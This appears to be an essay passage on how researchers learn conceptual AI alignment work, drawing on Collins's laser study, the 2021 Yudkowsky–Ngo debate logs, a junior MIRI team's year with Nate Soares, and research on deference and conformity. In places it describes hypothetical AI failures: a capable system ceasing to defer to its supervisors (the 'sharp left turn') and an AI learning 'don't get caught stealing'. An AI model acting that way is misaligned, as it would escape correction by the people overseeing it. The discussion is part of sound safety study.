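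If Polanyi is right, everyone learns research judgment partly by deferring to a master, and an apprentice may copy the master's mistakes along with the skill.

A transcript gives readers examples to imitate, but only of what the expert typed. In *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship*, Matuschak (2023) observes that people learn many skills from books and explainer videos, but that it is hard to become a good researcher that way.

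The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). In 1971 Collins tracked down seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced the year before. He reports that nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it.

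On these visits they learned, among other things, where to put a heavy component called a capacitor. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench. That made the wire to the top of the laser too long for the laser to work, for electrical reasons they hadn't thought about. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the top of the laser, whether or not they knew why it mattered.

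Experts could also be wrong about which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some of the missing knowledge, though, was withheld rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contained enough to prove you had done it, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Readers of the 2021 logs similarly lack the ideas about building AGI that Yudkowsky declined to publish.

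Collins meant his conclusion to cover theory as well as apparatus. He points out that a pupil can memorise rules for solving equations, but using the symbol *x* correctly depends on many understandings that no teacher lists. Writing seems to capture the steps of an argument much more fully than it captures how to build a laser, because an argument is made of words. But the log doesn't contain whatever let Yudkowsky find his objection to Ngo's suggestion within a minute. Peter Barnett, who later joined a junior team mentored by Soares, also came to think that public writing wasn't enough.

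Unlike people who try to learn from a transcript, the laser builders knew when they had succeeded, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins planned to compare them with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, until he realised that those physicists were still arguing about whether anyone's detector worked. Conceptual researchers are in much the same position as those physicists, because someone who has learned to think like Yudkowsky and someone who has only picked up his vocabulary can sound alike for a long time.

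### Do experts know how they reason?

Speakers in a transcript often explain their own thinking, and psychologists have found reasons to distrust such explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed studies and found that people often couldn't identify what had influenced their judgments or behaviour. When asked, people gave a plausible-sounding cause, and they were right when the real cause happened to be obvious.

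In one of these studies, Bem and McConnell had people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write it moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that they had changed their minds.

In the 2021 logs, Yudkowsky recalls how the idea of optimisation "clicked" for him, and Ngo estimates how far the debate had shifted his views. Both may be right, but a record made at the time would be better evidence.

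Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the errors came from the kind of question researchers had asked. People can report what they are paying attention to during a task, and those reports are useful evidence. Their reports go wrong when they are asked about something they never paid attention to, because they have to guess. Vague reports are also weaker evidence than specific ones. A person who says they broke a problem into smaller goals might be describing how they suppose people solve problems. If they can immediately name one of those goals, and it fits the rest of what they did, they probably had it in mind.

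The two papers disagree less than their reputations suggest, since Ericsson and Simon accept that people are poor judges of their own motives after the fact and defend thinking aloud instead.

A chat log is a less direct record of thinking than thinking aloud, because each speaker is writing for somebody else and can delete a sentence before sending it. But a reply sent within two minutes is closer to the speaker's thinking than a paper published six months later. What speakers do in a log is therefore more reliable evidence of how they think than what they say about it, and readers can sometimes check one against the other. For example, Yudkowsky's objection to having an AI do alignment research fits his earlier remark that he looks for the hard step in other people's plans.

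### What readers took from the 2021 logs

Yudkowsky saw people stumble over summarising his first log with Ngo, so in November 2021 he added a note to the top of it asking readers not to describe any point as his "MAIN idea" or "primary argument". He asked them to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is".

He explained that what he argues for depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. Years earlier he often had to defend the claim that superintelligence was possible, but by 2021 most of the people he talked to were having trouble with other things. He added that his wording describes what a reader observed, while the usual wording is a guess, often wrong, about his state of mind. Then he warned readers not to treat that as his main reason either.

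Readers reasonably want to know which points support the conclusion, but Yudkowsky's answer is that the most important point for each reader depends on where they are stuck. This makes a transcript harder to use. A mentor can ask where someone is stuck, but the log mostly covers the places where Ngo was stuck or where Yudkowsky had guessed he would be.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later reviewed one of the dialogues there. He loved the dialogues for making many of the important arguments about why alignment is hard, but he found their argument "kind of closed off" because someone who accepts it has little idea what to do next. Habryka wanted follow-up conversations, for instance between Yudkowsky and Soares, in which the participants took the arguments as given and asked "what's next" instead of "why not X?"

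He also wrote that he had spent about two years supporting people and plans that assumed these arguments were false, which he called one of the biggest mistakes of his life. He thought that engaging more closely with the dialogues might have prevented it. Yet he believed he had helped edit an early version of the one he was reviewing, months before it came out. Many of his plans were already under way by then, but he had read the arguments and agreed with them, and still took much longer to act on them. He blamed this partly on the field, where many people's jobs and funding depend on the arguments being wrong. One commenter on the review reached the opposite conclusion about Yudkowsky, and thought GPT had shown that an AI could be quite intelligent without being an agent.

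A very careful reader can take an idea from the logs and develop it in a way the speaker accepts. Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, summarized the debates on his blog and also wrote a post about motivated reasoning that built on something Yudkowsky had said in an earlier dialogue. Alexander wasn't sure that Yudkowsky would endorse his interpretation, but when the two held their own follow-up chat, Yudkowsky agreed with the post.

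The same chat also revealed a confusion. Alexander was asking why an AI wouldn't learn "don't steal", as most children do, instead of "don't get caught stealing". Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that an engineered system with the size and structure of a human brain, trained on the same experiences, would not learn the same lesson. Before explaining why, he checked whether Alexander agreed. Alexander had expected that it would, "maybe even tautologically".

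Yudkowsky explained, and Alexander reread the explanation and found his mistake, all in ten minutes. He had been treating two kinds of learning as one. Evolution shaped the human brain over millions of generations, and each child then learns with that brain by a different process. In AI training, roughly speaking, a single process has to do both jobs. After a break of about an hour, Alexander said that some of his remaining questions probably contained the same mistake.

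He hadn't learned this from reading and summarising the logs, though they may never have covered it directly. It became clear because Yudkowsky asked what answer he expected.

### Predicting the reply

A reader can do something similar alone by stopping before a reply and writing down what they expect it to say before reading on. Nobody has tested this on research transcripts, but it resembles what Qian and colleagues had their students do, and it makes reading less passive. The prediction should be written down because people who have just changed their minds are bad at remembering what they thought before.

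In the first log, Ngo wrote, "Human brains have been optimised very little for doing science." He concluded that it should be significantly easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world, which is closer to what humans evolved to do. A reader doing the exercise would stop here and write the answer they expect from Yudkowsky.

Suppose they write, "No, science is just as hard, because a scientist has to make plans too." Yudkowsky actually replied, three minutes later, that in "a certain broad sense" he agreed with what Ngo had literally said. But he objected that until Ngo knew what science and taking over the world have in common, Ngo would overestimate how much easier science is and how far an AI could go in it without also becoming able to take over the world.

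The reader had guessed the worry correctly, since both answers depend on science and conquest needing some of the same abilities. But the reader denied that science is easier than conquest, which Yudkowsky was willing to grant. He still doubted that anyone could build the ability to do science without the ability to conquer. Next time, the reader might ask whether the conclusion could be false even if the premise is true.

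The reader did better than Yudkowsky in one respect, because they named planning as something that science and conquest have in common, and he named nothing in his reply. Ngo also noticed the omission and suggested that they go into the details. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't had much luck explaining them to people.

A reader who counts every difference as their own error will learn to imitate Yudkowsky, whether or not he is right. They can avoid this by writing two answers, one they expect from him and one they believe. Predicting Ngo's replies is also useful, since he often asks for the missing reason. Two juniors can do the exercise together and argue about their answers before reading on, as the more successful students did with their tapes. If they have a mentor, they can bring the predictions that went wrong for reasons they can't find in the log.

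## A junior team mentored by Nate Soares, 2022–2023

A year after moderating the debates between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Nate Soares became the senior participant in a much longer series of conversations. In September 2022, three junior researchers, Vivek Hebbar, Thomas Kwa and Peter Barnett, started a project at MIRI with Soares loosely mentoring them. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen in May. About one week in six, the team talked to Soares for roughly four hours a day. Between those weeks they had a text channel, which they found less useful.

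When the project ended in September 2023, Kwa wanted to write about it but couldn't get started. Two facilitators from LessWrong each spent several hours interviewing him in writing, and Hebbar, Gillen and Barnett added their own statements. The resulting dialogue, by Bird Concept and colleagues, is probably the fullest public record of anyone mentoring conceptual alignment research. It consists of first-person accounts written while memories were fresh. Lucassen and Larsen don't appear in it, and Soares saw it only after the others had written it.

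### From the sharp left turn to goal-directed thinking

The project began with what Soares calls the "sharp left turn". He worries that as an AI system becomes more capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations but its good behaviour won't. For example, people might train a system both to do research and to defer to its supervisors. If it then discovered much better ways of doing research, it might stop deferring to them.

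Kwa describes this as an observation that abilities sometimes generalise further than good behaviour does, for instance when only a shallow overseer enforces the good behaviour, plus a claim that practical AGI designs will very likely meet such conditions. He doesn't consider it a well-defined type of failure.

According to Barnett, the team first asked how existing alignment proposals would fail and how to avoid those failures. They hoped to eventually write something like *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential paper on how a trained system could acquire goals of its own, but they never did. Instead, they tried to understand Soares's picture of the problem, which led them to study idealised goal-directed thinking, the "consequentialism" of the 2021 logs. As Barnett understood him, Soares believed that researchers who don't understand this kind of thinking won't see how their proposals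 fail.

### Two intuitions in tension

Soares's main method was to resolve a conflict between two intuitions, as in the earlier example of inferring preferences from behaviour. The team practised this on the problem of free will. Suppose Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve. Asher felt able to swerve, but if the universe is deterministic, it seems Asher couldn't have.

Kwa's first reaction was that the contradiction is just a confusion about the word "could" and disappears once its two meanings are separated. "Could" might mean that Asher felt able to swerve, which is true, or that Asher will swerve if the universe runs forward from the same starting point, which is false.

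In a later comment under the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa explained that a researcher shouldn't stop there, because someone who settles for the definitions no longer feels the pull of either intuition and so loses the path to further insights. Another commenter proposed a third meaning, that Asher counterfactually could have driven off the cliff. This is closer to what a person needs when making a decision, since choosing involves asking what would follow from options one won't take. How to answer that question for an agent that is a deterministic program is a real problem in decision theory, which the two definitions of "could" hide.

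Kwa divides the method into finding a pair of intuitions and then examining them with philosophy, mathematics and computer science. He came to feel much more competent at examining intuitions, but he never learned to find them and didn't know how Soares did it. When teammates tried to share their own intuitions, they seemed to him "dumb or inscrutable". He thought Gillen or Hebbar might be better at finding them, since they had met with Soares more often.

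So over a year of conversation, Kwa learned the part he considers "basically just normal research", but the part that depends most on research judgment remained mysterious to him.

### Gillen's agent

Gillen gave the clearest example of the method in use. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal means. This is hard because an agent's goal has to refer to something in its picture of the world, and learning can replace that picture.

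He started with an agent whose picture of the world was a Bayes net, a diagram of variables whose links record how the probability of each depends on others. Suppose one variable is whether a room is warm, another is whether the heater is on, and the agent wants the room to be warm. If the agent later learns about the boiler and the thermostat, it can replace the link between heater and room with a more detailed model and keep the variable for whether the room is warm. Different models in a Bayes net can share variables in this way. Gillen contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning in which each hypothesis is a completely separate model of the world.

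Barnett then noticed that the agent didn't seem able to plan to gather evidence. Suppose, for example, that the agent thinks the room has a 60% chance of being cold. Heating a cold room makes it comfortable, but heating a warm one makes it too hot. If the agent turns on the heater without checking, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it reads a thermometer first and turns on the heater only if the room is cold, it always succeeds.

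But reading a thermometer doesn't change the temperature. The reading is valuable only because the agent will act on it. An agent that models the room and the thermometer but not its own later decision misses this. It will expect to succeed 60% of the time whether or not it looks, so it has no reason to look.

The agent therefore has to model itself planning in the future. But it can't work out exactly what it will decide without doing all of that planning now. MIRI researchers had already studied versions of this problem in their work on Vingean reflection, which is about trusting a later and smarter version of oneself, and logical induction, which is about assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished reasoning. Gillen's group unintentionally found a reason for that work, and he came to respect it more.

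Gillen found making the model concrete the hardest part. Problems seemed minor and easy to fix until he had a version small enough to work through on paper. Each fix then exposed another fault, and many faults remained at the end. He said the exercise helped him think more clearly but produced nothing new to other people.

That is a modest research result, but it seems to have been good training. Gillen learned why an existing theory has the parts it has, which he might have missed if he had only read the finished papers. Barnett, another junior, raised the objection that moved the work forward, and this took none of Soares's time.

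### Four accounts of the same year

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by what the team produced. The team would take up a problem, decide it was intractable or beside the point, and drop it after a few days or months. He felt he learned very little from these failures. He had wanted to be given concrete computer science problems, and when he realised around March 2023 that the project wasn't generating enough of them, he cut his hours to a quarter of full-time.

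Kwa also found Soares hard to talk to. Soares would state a surprising claim about alignment as if it were obvious and not really explain it, or explain it through an odd analogy. For example, Kwa didn't find it helpful when Soares said that an AI might fail to learn a property well even if people trained it for that property, just as Soares still wouldn't be able to beat grandmasters if someone trained him to predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

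Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood or was taking a mistaken approach. Kwa believed this "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him". Kwa had many disagreements with Soares and thought he could probably be talked out of about a third of them, but he was too afraid to raise them all because he expected Soares would despair and stop talking to him.

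This kind of self-censorship directly impedes learning. Kwa estimated that conversation could have corrected a third of his disagreements, and he might have been right about some of the rest. By staying quiet, he left his own errors and any of Soares's uncorrected.

Gillen had a strongly positive experience and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He called the mentoring on research methods in the last few months "incredibly valuable". Soares would look at the team's work, point out where it was going wrong, and describe the warning signs of similar mistakes. Gillen agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and estimated that communication problems had slowed it by a factor of about two.

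He was puzzled by Kwa's complaint about concrete problems, since learning to turn a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of the point. Kwa answered that people learn a skill best on tasks where they succeed at least half the time, and the team was nowhere near that. They can both be right, because a team may need to practice this skill and still be given problems too hard to learn it from. Gillen counted "quite a number of successes", so the difficulty may have been closer to right for him than for Kwa.

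Hebbar wrote briefly that he had a clear enough problem to work on, although it was far from formally defined. He was still pursuing a direction from late June that he said he would never have found without Soares. He suggested that someone can understand an unformalised problem well enough to work on it but be unable to convey that understanding to anyone else. If so, two team members could attend the same meeting and only one would leave with something to work on.

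Barnett placed himself between Kwa and Gillen. He thought the team often lost several months to work that Soares didn't consider promising. Soares later seemed to believe that the goal from the start had been to understand thinking, but Barnett didn't remember it that way. He guessed that Soares had held back either to test the team's research taste or because he thought telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett answered that "you can tell people to do things and sometimes they will do them".

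But Barnett also said he had become much better at thinking about alignment. He could now put on his "Nate-hat" and explain why a proposal would break. He didn't think anyone could get this picture of the problem from MIRI's public writing alone. Kwa said Soares's original post on the sharp left turn had once seemed vague but now felt perfectly natural, though he gave it less than an 80% chance of being basically true. In *Possible post on suspicious multidimensional pessimism*, Kwa had suspected that either MIRI was too pessimistic across the board or everyone else was too optimistic. He said his views had become more nuanced after working with Soares.

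### Permission or approval?

One episode went wrong for reasons other than anyone's temper. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, Kwa asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two ideas. One was to build a system with understandable inner workings that could solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer a style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months, made little progress and went back for advice. Soares then said he had never been very excited about either.

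Soares remembered Kwa asking whether he could learn the abstract skills by studying the insides of a small language model. Soares replied that he didn't see how, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he had something to learn. He was trying to teach Kwa to follow his own curiosity and learn from the results. Soares said he would have been doing such experiments himself if he had seen a way to solve alignment with them.

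Soares and Kwa largely agree about what Soares said. Soares meant to give permission, but Kwa, who had asked for a project his mentor would approve of, took it as approval. A junior in that position could ask the senior how likely the project is to produce anything useful, since an answer of 2% would be hard to mistake for enthusiasm.

Soares also described how the arrangement began. Hebbar had asked his opinion of some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn. Soares wasn't convinced by the arguments but thought they were more concrete than most. Hebbar suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much attention, so they settled on intermittent attention and gave the mentorship what he called a "sad/grudging shot". He added that the hopes driving the project weren't his.

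He wrote this from memory after only skimming the dialogue, but Kwa's account fits it. Kwa knew that Soares would have limited time and joined anyway, mainly because Hebbar had impressed him and he thought there was a small chance of a very large success. Kwa was also sure that, given what the team knew beforehand, it couldn't have expected to do better without Soares, because the purpose of the project was to learn how Soares thinks.

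Soares's explanation accounts for the rare meetings. It accounts less well for the months Barnett thought the team had lost, since a mentor with little time has more reason to say early that a direction looks unpromising.

### Frustration and despair

The dialogue set off a long argument in the comments, most of which LessWrong's moderators moved to a separate page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*. Alex Turner, who had worked in alignment for years but wasn't on the team, described a 90-minute conversation with Soares in July 2022 that, he said, killed his excitement for engaging with MIRI's circle and punctured his excitement for alignment theory. According to his notes, Soares kept saying that he hadn't yet ruled out some unflattering explanation of how Turner was reasoning. Soares said he did this because politer statements weren't getting his point across.

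Turner cooperated for the first half of the conversation and mostly felt steamrolled. He then treated it as a sparring match, calling out claims he found shaky, and it felt pretty even. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use double crux with a forceful senior colleague, because double crux requires the cooperative attitude that served Turner worse.

Soares apologised to Turner and accepted that, as the more senior person, he was more responsible for making such conversations go well. He said he had been frustrated with Turner, and he thought an onlooker would have seen him raise his voice and be mean in some of his replies. But he said he had felt despair with Hebbar's team, and he thought an onlooker would have seen someone sad and pained who spoke quietly, struggled for words, told annoying parables and didn't seem to expect any of it to work.

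Turner could push back against a harsh claim, but a junior may find despair harder to answer because a sigh contains no claim to rebut. Soares suspected that talking to someone who has lost hope in the conversation affects some people badly. He said academics usually avoid this by hiding how little hope they have, from others or from themselves, which he wasn't willing to do.

Barnett said that in some of the team's meetings, someone would ask a question and Soares would give a long speech that made them feel stupid for asking, or answer a different question because he had assumed they meant something sillier. It was hard to interrupt and correct him, and eventually one could "just kind of give up". Barnett conceded that their questions often turned out to be confused. But working out which questions make sense is the purpose of deconfusion, so a mentor should expect confused ones. Barnett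 thought Soares could have given almost exactly the same feedback without making anyone feel bad.

Others in the thread doubted that this is always possible. One commenter imagined a senior telling a junior that their idea has a particular flaw, which is an instance of a general problem. The junior patches the flaw, and the senior says that the problem is still there and that more patches will only make it harder to see. The junior feels dismissed, although the senior may be right and may have had the same conversation many times. The commenter thought the senior could be more graceful, for example by mentioning those earlier conversations, but wasn't breaking any norm.

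People also differ in how much this bothers them. Someone who had evidently worked with both men found Soares and Kwa about equally respectful, but acknowledged being unusually compatible with Soares's style.

### The communication handbook

After the conversation with Turner, Soares wrote to him that he should obviously give his own warnings to anyone who wanted to discuss alignment ideas with him. Soares remembered taking Hebbar on a long walk and listing the ways that working together might be unpleasant. Hebbar did not remember a warning at first but later thought he had probably received one. Soares assumed Hebbar would warn the people he hired but never asked him to, which Soares later called silly. Barnett became fully aware of the problem only at the team's first in-person meetings, in December 2022.

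Soares had meanwhile been turning his list of flaws into a written communication handbook. It describes twelve ways that conversations with him can fail, including condescension, dismissal and tunnel vision, and offers other ways of talking that people can ask for. The team first received it from someone who knew Soares, after asking for tips.

The handbook didn't work well. Soares reported that nobody used any of its options or asked to switch to another style of conversation. Switching did seem to help when he noticed he was getting frustrated and suggested it himself. He had even more success lying on the floor in a funny hat while the other person stood. This makes sense, because a junior who uses the handbook has to interrupt the senior and say the conversation is going badly, which is very hard for someone who is intimidated. The junior doesn't have to do that when the senior suggests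 the change.

Barnett wished he had known earlier so the team could have prepared, but he doubted a warning would have changed anyone's decision to join. Later, MIRI's new research manager announced that Soares no longer managed anyone directly and that new researchers wouldn't need to deal with him. Anyone who wanted him as a manager would first read accounts like these and talk to people who had worked with him. They could then start with a trial period and change managers if it went badly.

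### Secrecy

Soares kept most of his specific ideas about how minds work from the team because he thought they were close to ideas that could speed up AI development. The juniors were therefore trying to learn his way of thinking without seeing many of its results. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing the ideas but reasoned that a team good enough to succeed could do good work without them, and that this team probably wouldn't succeed.

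The team members also had to keep anything Soares shared within the project unless he approved, though they could share their own ideas freely. But the purpose of the project was to absorb his way of thinking, so almost every idea they had was partly his. Before sharing one, they would have needed a long discussion about which thoughts it came from. In practice this discouraged them from sharing anything.

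In the comments under the dialogue, Kwa estimated the danger they were trying to avoid, stressing that the numbers were very rough:

P(danger) = P(the way of thinking is useful for building AI) × P(it spreads, if useful)

He estimated a 15% chance that it would spread if they were careful, and a 50% chance if they talked to many people without publishing. During the project he would have given a 45% chance that it was useful, so being careful reduced the danger from about 22% to 7%. By late 2023 he had lowered the 45% to 15%, which meant that being careful had reduced the danger by only about five percentage points, from about 7% to 2%.

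Because the team worked privately, it missed out on outside criticism. Near the end, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, who told them that their ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists for there to be many easy discoveries left. Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard Shlegeris's objections sooner. Kwa thought the team should have worked openly until it produced something impressive and only then gone private.

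Gillen considered the secrecy requirements basically reasonable. Soares said the team had also misunderstood these. Under his agreement with Hebbar, the others were supposed to follow Hebbar's judgment about what to keep secret, not Soares's, and he had tried several times to tell them so. Kwa then corrected his own account, saying that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases and that the team had usually preferred to ask him. Some of the restriction therefore came from juniors following a rule that Soares says he never made.

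### What went wrong, and how anyone could tell

The team's inexperience and the difficulty of the problem would probably have been enough to prevent a breakthrough. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. More experienced people at MIRI had worked on related questions for years without solving alignment, so the team's lack of results is weak evidence of how well Soares mentored them.

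What the juniors learned and what they left unsaid are better measures of the mentoring, and timing explains some of the differences between them on both. Barnett remembered a sudden improvement around June 2023, when the team came to understand what Soares wanted and began to practise specific research methods. Gillen had joined in May, when the others could already warn him about the difficulties, and he most valued the mentoring from the last few months. Hebbar's promising direction also dates from June. Kwa had been working quarter-time since March, so he was fully involved during the worst of the project but missed much of the later improvement.

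The status gap is harder to separate from Soares's manner. Barnett said conversations with Soares about anything other than alignment were often fun and kind, although Soares was just as senior in those. So status can't be the whole explanation, but a junior researcher also has less to lose in a chat about something else. Turner didn't work for Soares and was still badly affected, which suggests that manner matters even without a mentor's authority. But Turner had admired Soares, and said this made it worse.

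One person in the thread thought instead that Soares communicates sensible ideas perfectly well, and only seems to communicate badly when his ideas are wrong. The juniors' experience doesn't rule this out. Barnett can predict Soares's objections to a proposal, but someone could learn to do that whether or not the objections are sound. Barnett was still working out what he believed. The team also kept much of its work private, so outsiders can't judge it.

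There is also no comparable team that worked without Soares. Kwa noted that the whole field gained more concrete research directions that year, so he might have improved anyway. But the evidence that he censored himself doesn't depend on a comparison. Kwa knew which disagreements he was keeping to himself, and Barnett, who was far more positive about what he had learned, endorsed Kwa's description of those conversations.

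Barnett said that, looking back, he would probably still join. He was grateful to Soares and credited him with most of what he had learned, but wasn't convinced that learning it had to be so painful.

### Where they went next

Kwa looked for projects with better feedback, and for collaborators with a PhD or published papers. He hoped to start with clean, tractable problems and work up to mildly confusing ones. He had also argued that the field needed data more than early deconfusion, though a commenter changed his mind about some of his historical examples. He later joined METR, where he was a lead author on its 2025 study of how long a task AI systems can complete. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress.

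Gillen wanted to keep working on the most confusing problems because few others were. He planned to practise on similar but easier ones, partly to test whether he was good enough at this kind of work to continue.

Barnett had wondered whether the technical problem was too hard and whether he should turn to communication and politics. He is now on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. MIRI announced that fellows in the team's eight-week research fellowship in early 2026 could spend the first week designing their own project or choosing one from a list the team had already scoped.

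## Why juniors defer or stay silent, and what reduces it

A junior can adopt a senior's belief, choose work because the senior approves of it, or hide a disagreement. Hiding a disagreement is self-censorship, and a junior can do it without deferring, though people tend to call all three deference. Kwa, for example, kept quiet about disagreements with Soares that he still held.

Adopting someone else's belief is often reasonable. In *The problem of graceful deference*, the researcher tsvibt observes that people can become experts on a few questions, but never on most of the ones they care about.

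Choosing approved work can be reasonable too, even for a junior who doubts that the senior is right. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda imagines ten good researchers with ten different views. A newcomer might give each view a 10% chance of being right, but will get much more done by picking one researcher and fully adopting their agenda.

Newcomers who defer to others when choosing what to work on risk forgetting that they did so. When people asked tsvibt in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he explained how it would help researchers understand what sorts of agents are possible. He now wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that" and added that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thinks this kind of deference led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI.

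Hiding a disagreement always removes information, whether the junior or the senior is right. Staying silent may still be prudent for a junior who needs the senior's good opinion. In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 21 of the 123 respondents said a mentor's reference was one way the programme had helped them. The sample was small and probably skewed towards more successful alumni.

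### A senior and five juniors

Suppose a senior and five juniors each answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely to begin with. The senior is right 80% of the time and each junior 60%, and their errors are independent. The senior's answer alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that it is correct. Each junior who agrees multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each who dissents divides them by 1.5:

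odds that the senior is right = 4 × 1.5^(number who agree − number who dissent)

| Juniors who dissent | Chance that the senior is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 5 | 35% |

If four juniors dissent and one agrees, the senior is still slightly more likely to be right. If all five dissent, there is about a 65% chance that the juniors are right. So if all five disagree but one says nothing, and the senior takes the silence for agreement, the senior will keep an answer that is probably wrong.

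This can happen even when the juniors aren't timid. A junior who disagrees with the senior, and knows only their two answers and how often each of them is right, should give the senior a 73% chance of being correct, so it makes sense for the junior to adopt the senior's answer. But if all five juniors disagree at first and then report the senior's answer as their own, the senior hears five agreements and becomes 97% confident, when their original answers justify only 35%.

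With these figures, all the juniors disagree with the senior on only about 2.4% of questions, and siding with them each time would raise the group's accuracy only from 80% to 80.7%. More accurate juniors would help much more. If each is right 70% of the time, the senior should side with them whenever at least four dissent, and the group's accuracy rises to 88%.

Votes also leave out the reasons behind them. In conceptual research, one good counterexample is stronger evidence than five votes, and a junior who speaks up may have one that the senior can check.

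### When the juniors have read the same posts

The calculation assumes that the five juniors judge independently, but people who learned from the same texts can all make the same mistake. Suppose that on one question in ten, all five repeat the same thing they have read, which is right 60% of the time, and that otherwise they think independently. Then when all five dissent, the senior has a 60% chance of being right instead of 35%. If they always repeat what they have read, their shared dissent is no stronger evidence than one junior's, and the senior's chance is 73%.

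If the others rely on a shared source for just one question in 25, that is enough to make the senior slightly more likely to be right when they all disagree with the senior. Independent people seldom all disagree with someone who is usually right, so even a small chance of a shared source can make it the more likely explanation.

If the juniors learned from the senior's texts and often repeat the senior's answer, their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right, but their disagreement should not be discounted.

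Young alignment researchers share many sources. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field.

### How a group settles on the wrong answer

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how sensible people can all end up copying a mistake. In their model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each has a private hint, which is right with probability *p*, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints.

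The first person follows their own hint. The second does the same if it matches the first choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two people made the same choice, the third should copy them even if their own hint points the other way. The third person's choice then tells the fourth nothing new, so the fourth copies too, and so does everyone after. This is an information cascade, and in a long line the chance that one forms around the wrong option is

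(2 − p)(1 − p) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

When *p* is 60%, this comes to about 37%, so a crowd of any size does barely better than one person acting alone, who is wrong 40% of the time. If 101 such people voted privately instead, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. A cascade rests on so few hints that one person who reveals an independent reason can sometimes end it.

Nanda gives an example from alignment. Nanda works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob would doubt Alice if she were the only one who believed in the problem, but he sees two people who do, so he works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three people who believe in it.

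In the model, nobody minds disagreeing, but the subjects of Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s did. Asch asked groups of students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real subject spoke. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the group answered wrongly, the 123 subjects went along with it in 36.8% of their answers, though about a quarter never did.

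When another person in the room gave the right answer, subjects went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. In one variation, the dissenter gave an answer that was even further off than the majority's, and the subjects' error rate still fell to 9%.

Asch's subjects had an easy task, judging lines, and had nothing to gain or lose from what the others thought. A 1996 review by Rod Bond and Peter Smith of 133 such experiments found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But in conceptual research the correct answer is far less obvious, and the person a junior disagrees with may control a grant, so juniors are more likely to stay silent than Asch's percentages suggest.

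### Silence at work

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded rates. Interviews suggested that nurses in those units were more willing to report their mistakes. In 1999 she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that members asked for help and discussed errors more in teams with "psychological safety", a shared belief that it is safe to take risks in front of one another. This was a correlation, and discussing errors well may itself make teams feel safe. Still, the findings suggest that a mentor who hears no objections should be careful about taking this as a good sign.

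James Detert and Edmondson (2011) looked for the unspoken rules that keep employees quiet. They began with interviews at a large technology company, where many people described staying silent without any bad experience of their boss. From these and later surveys they identified five beliefs:

- The boss feels attached to the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
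- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up harms a career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly kept quiet more, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other differences between workers and workplaces. So juniors may stay silent even with a kind mentor, because they learned these beliefs elsewhere. The belief about solid data seems especially harmful in deconfusion, where a useful objection often begins as "something about this definition bothers me".

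A senior's influence on what other people work on is easier to see once the senior is gone. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who died in mid-career with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about 20% less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

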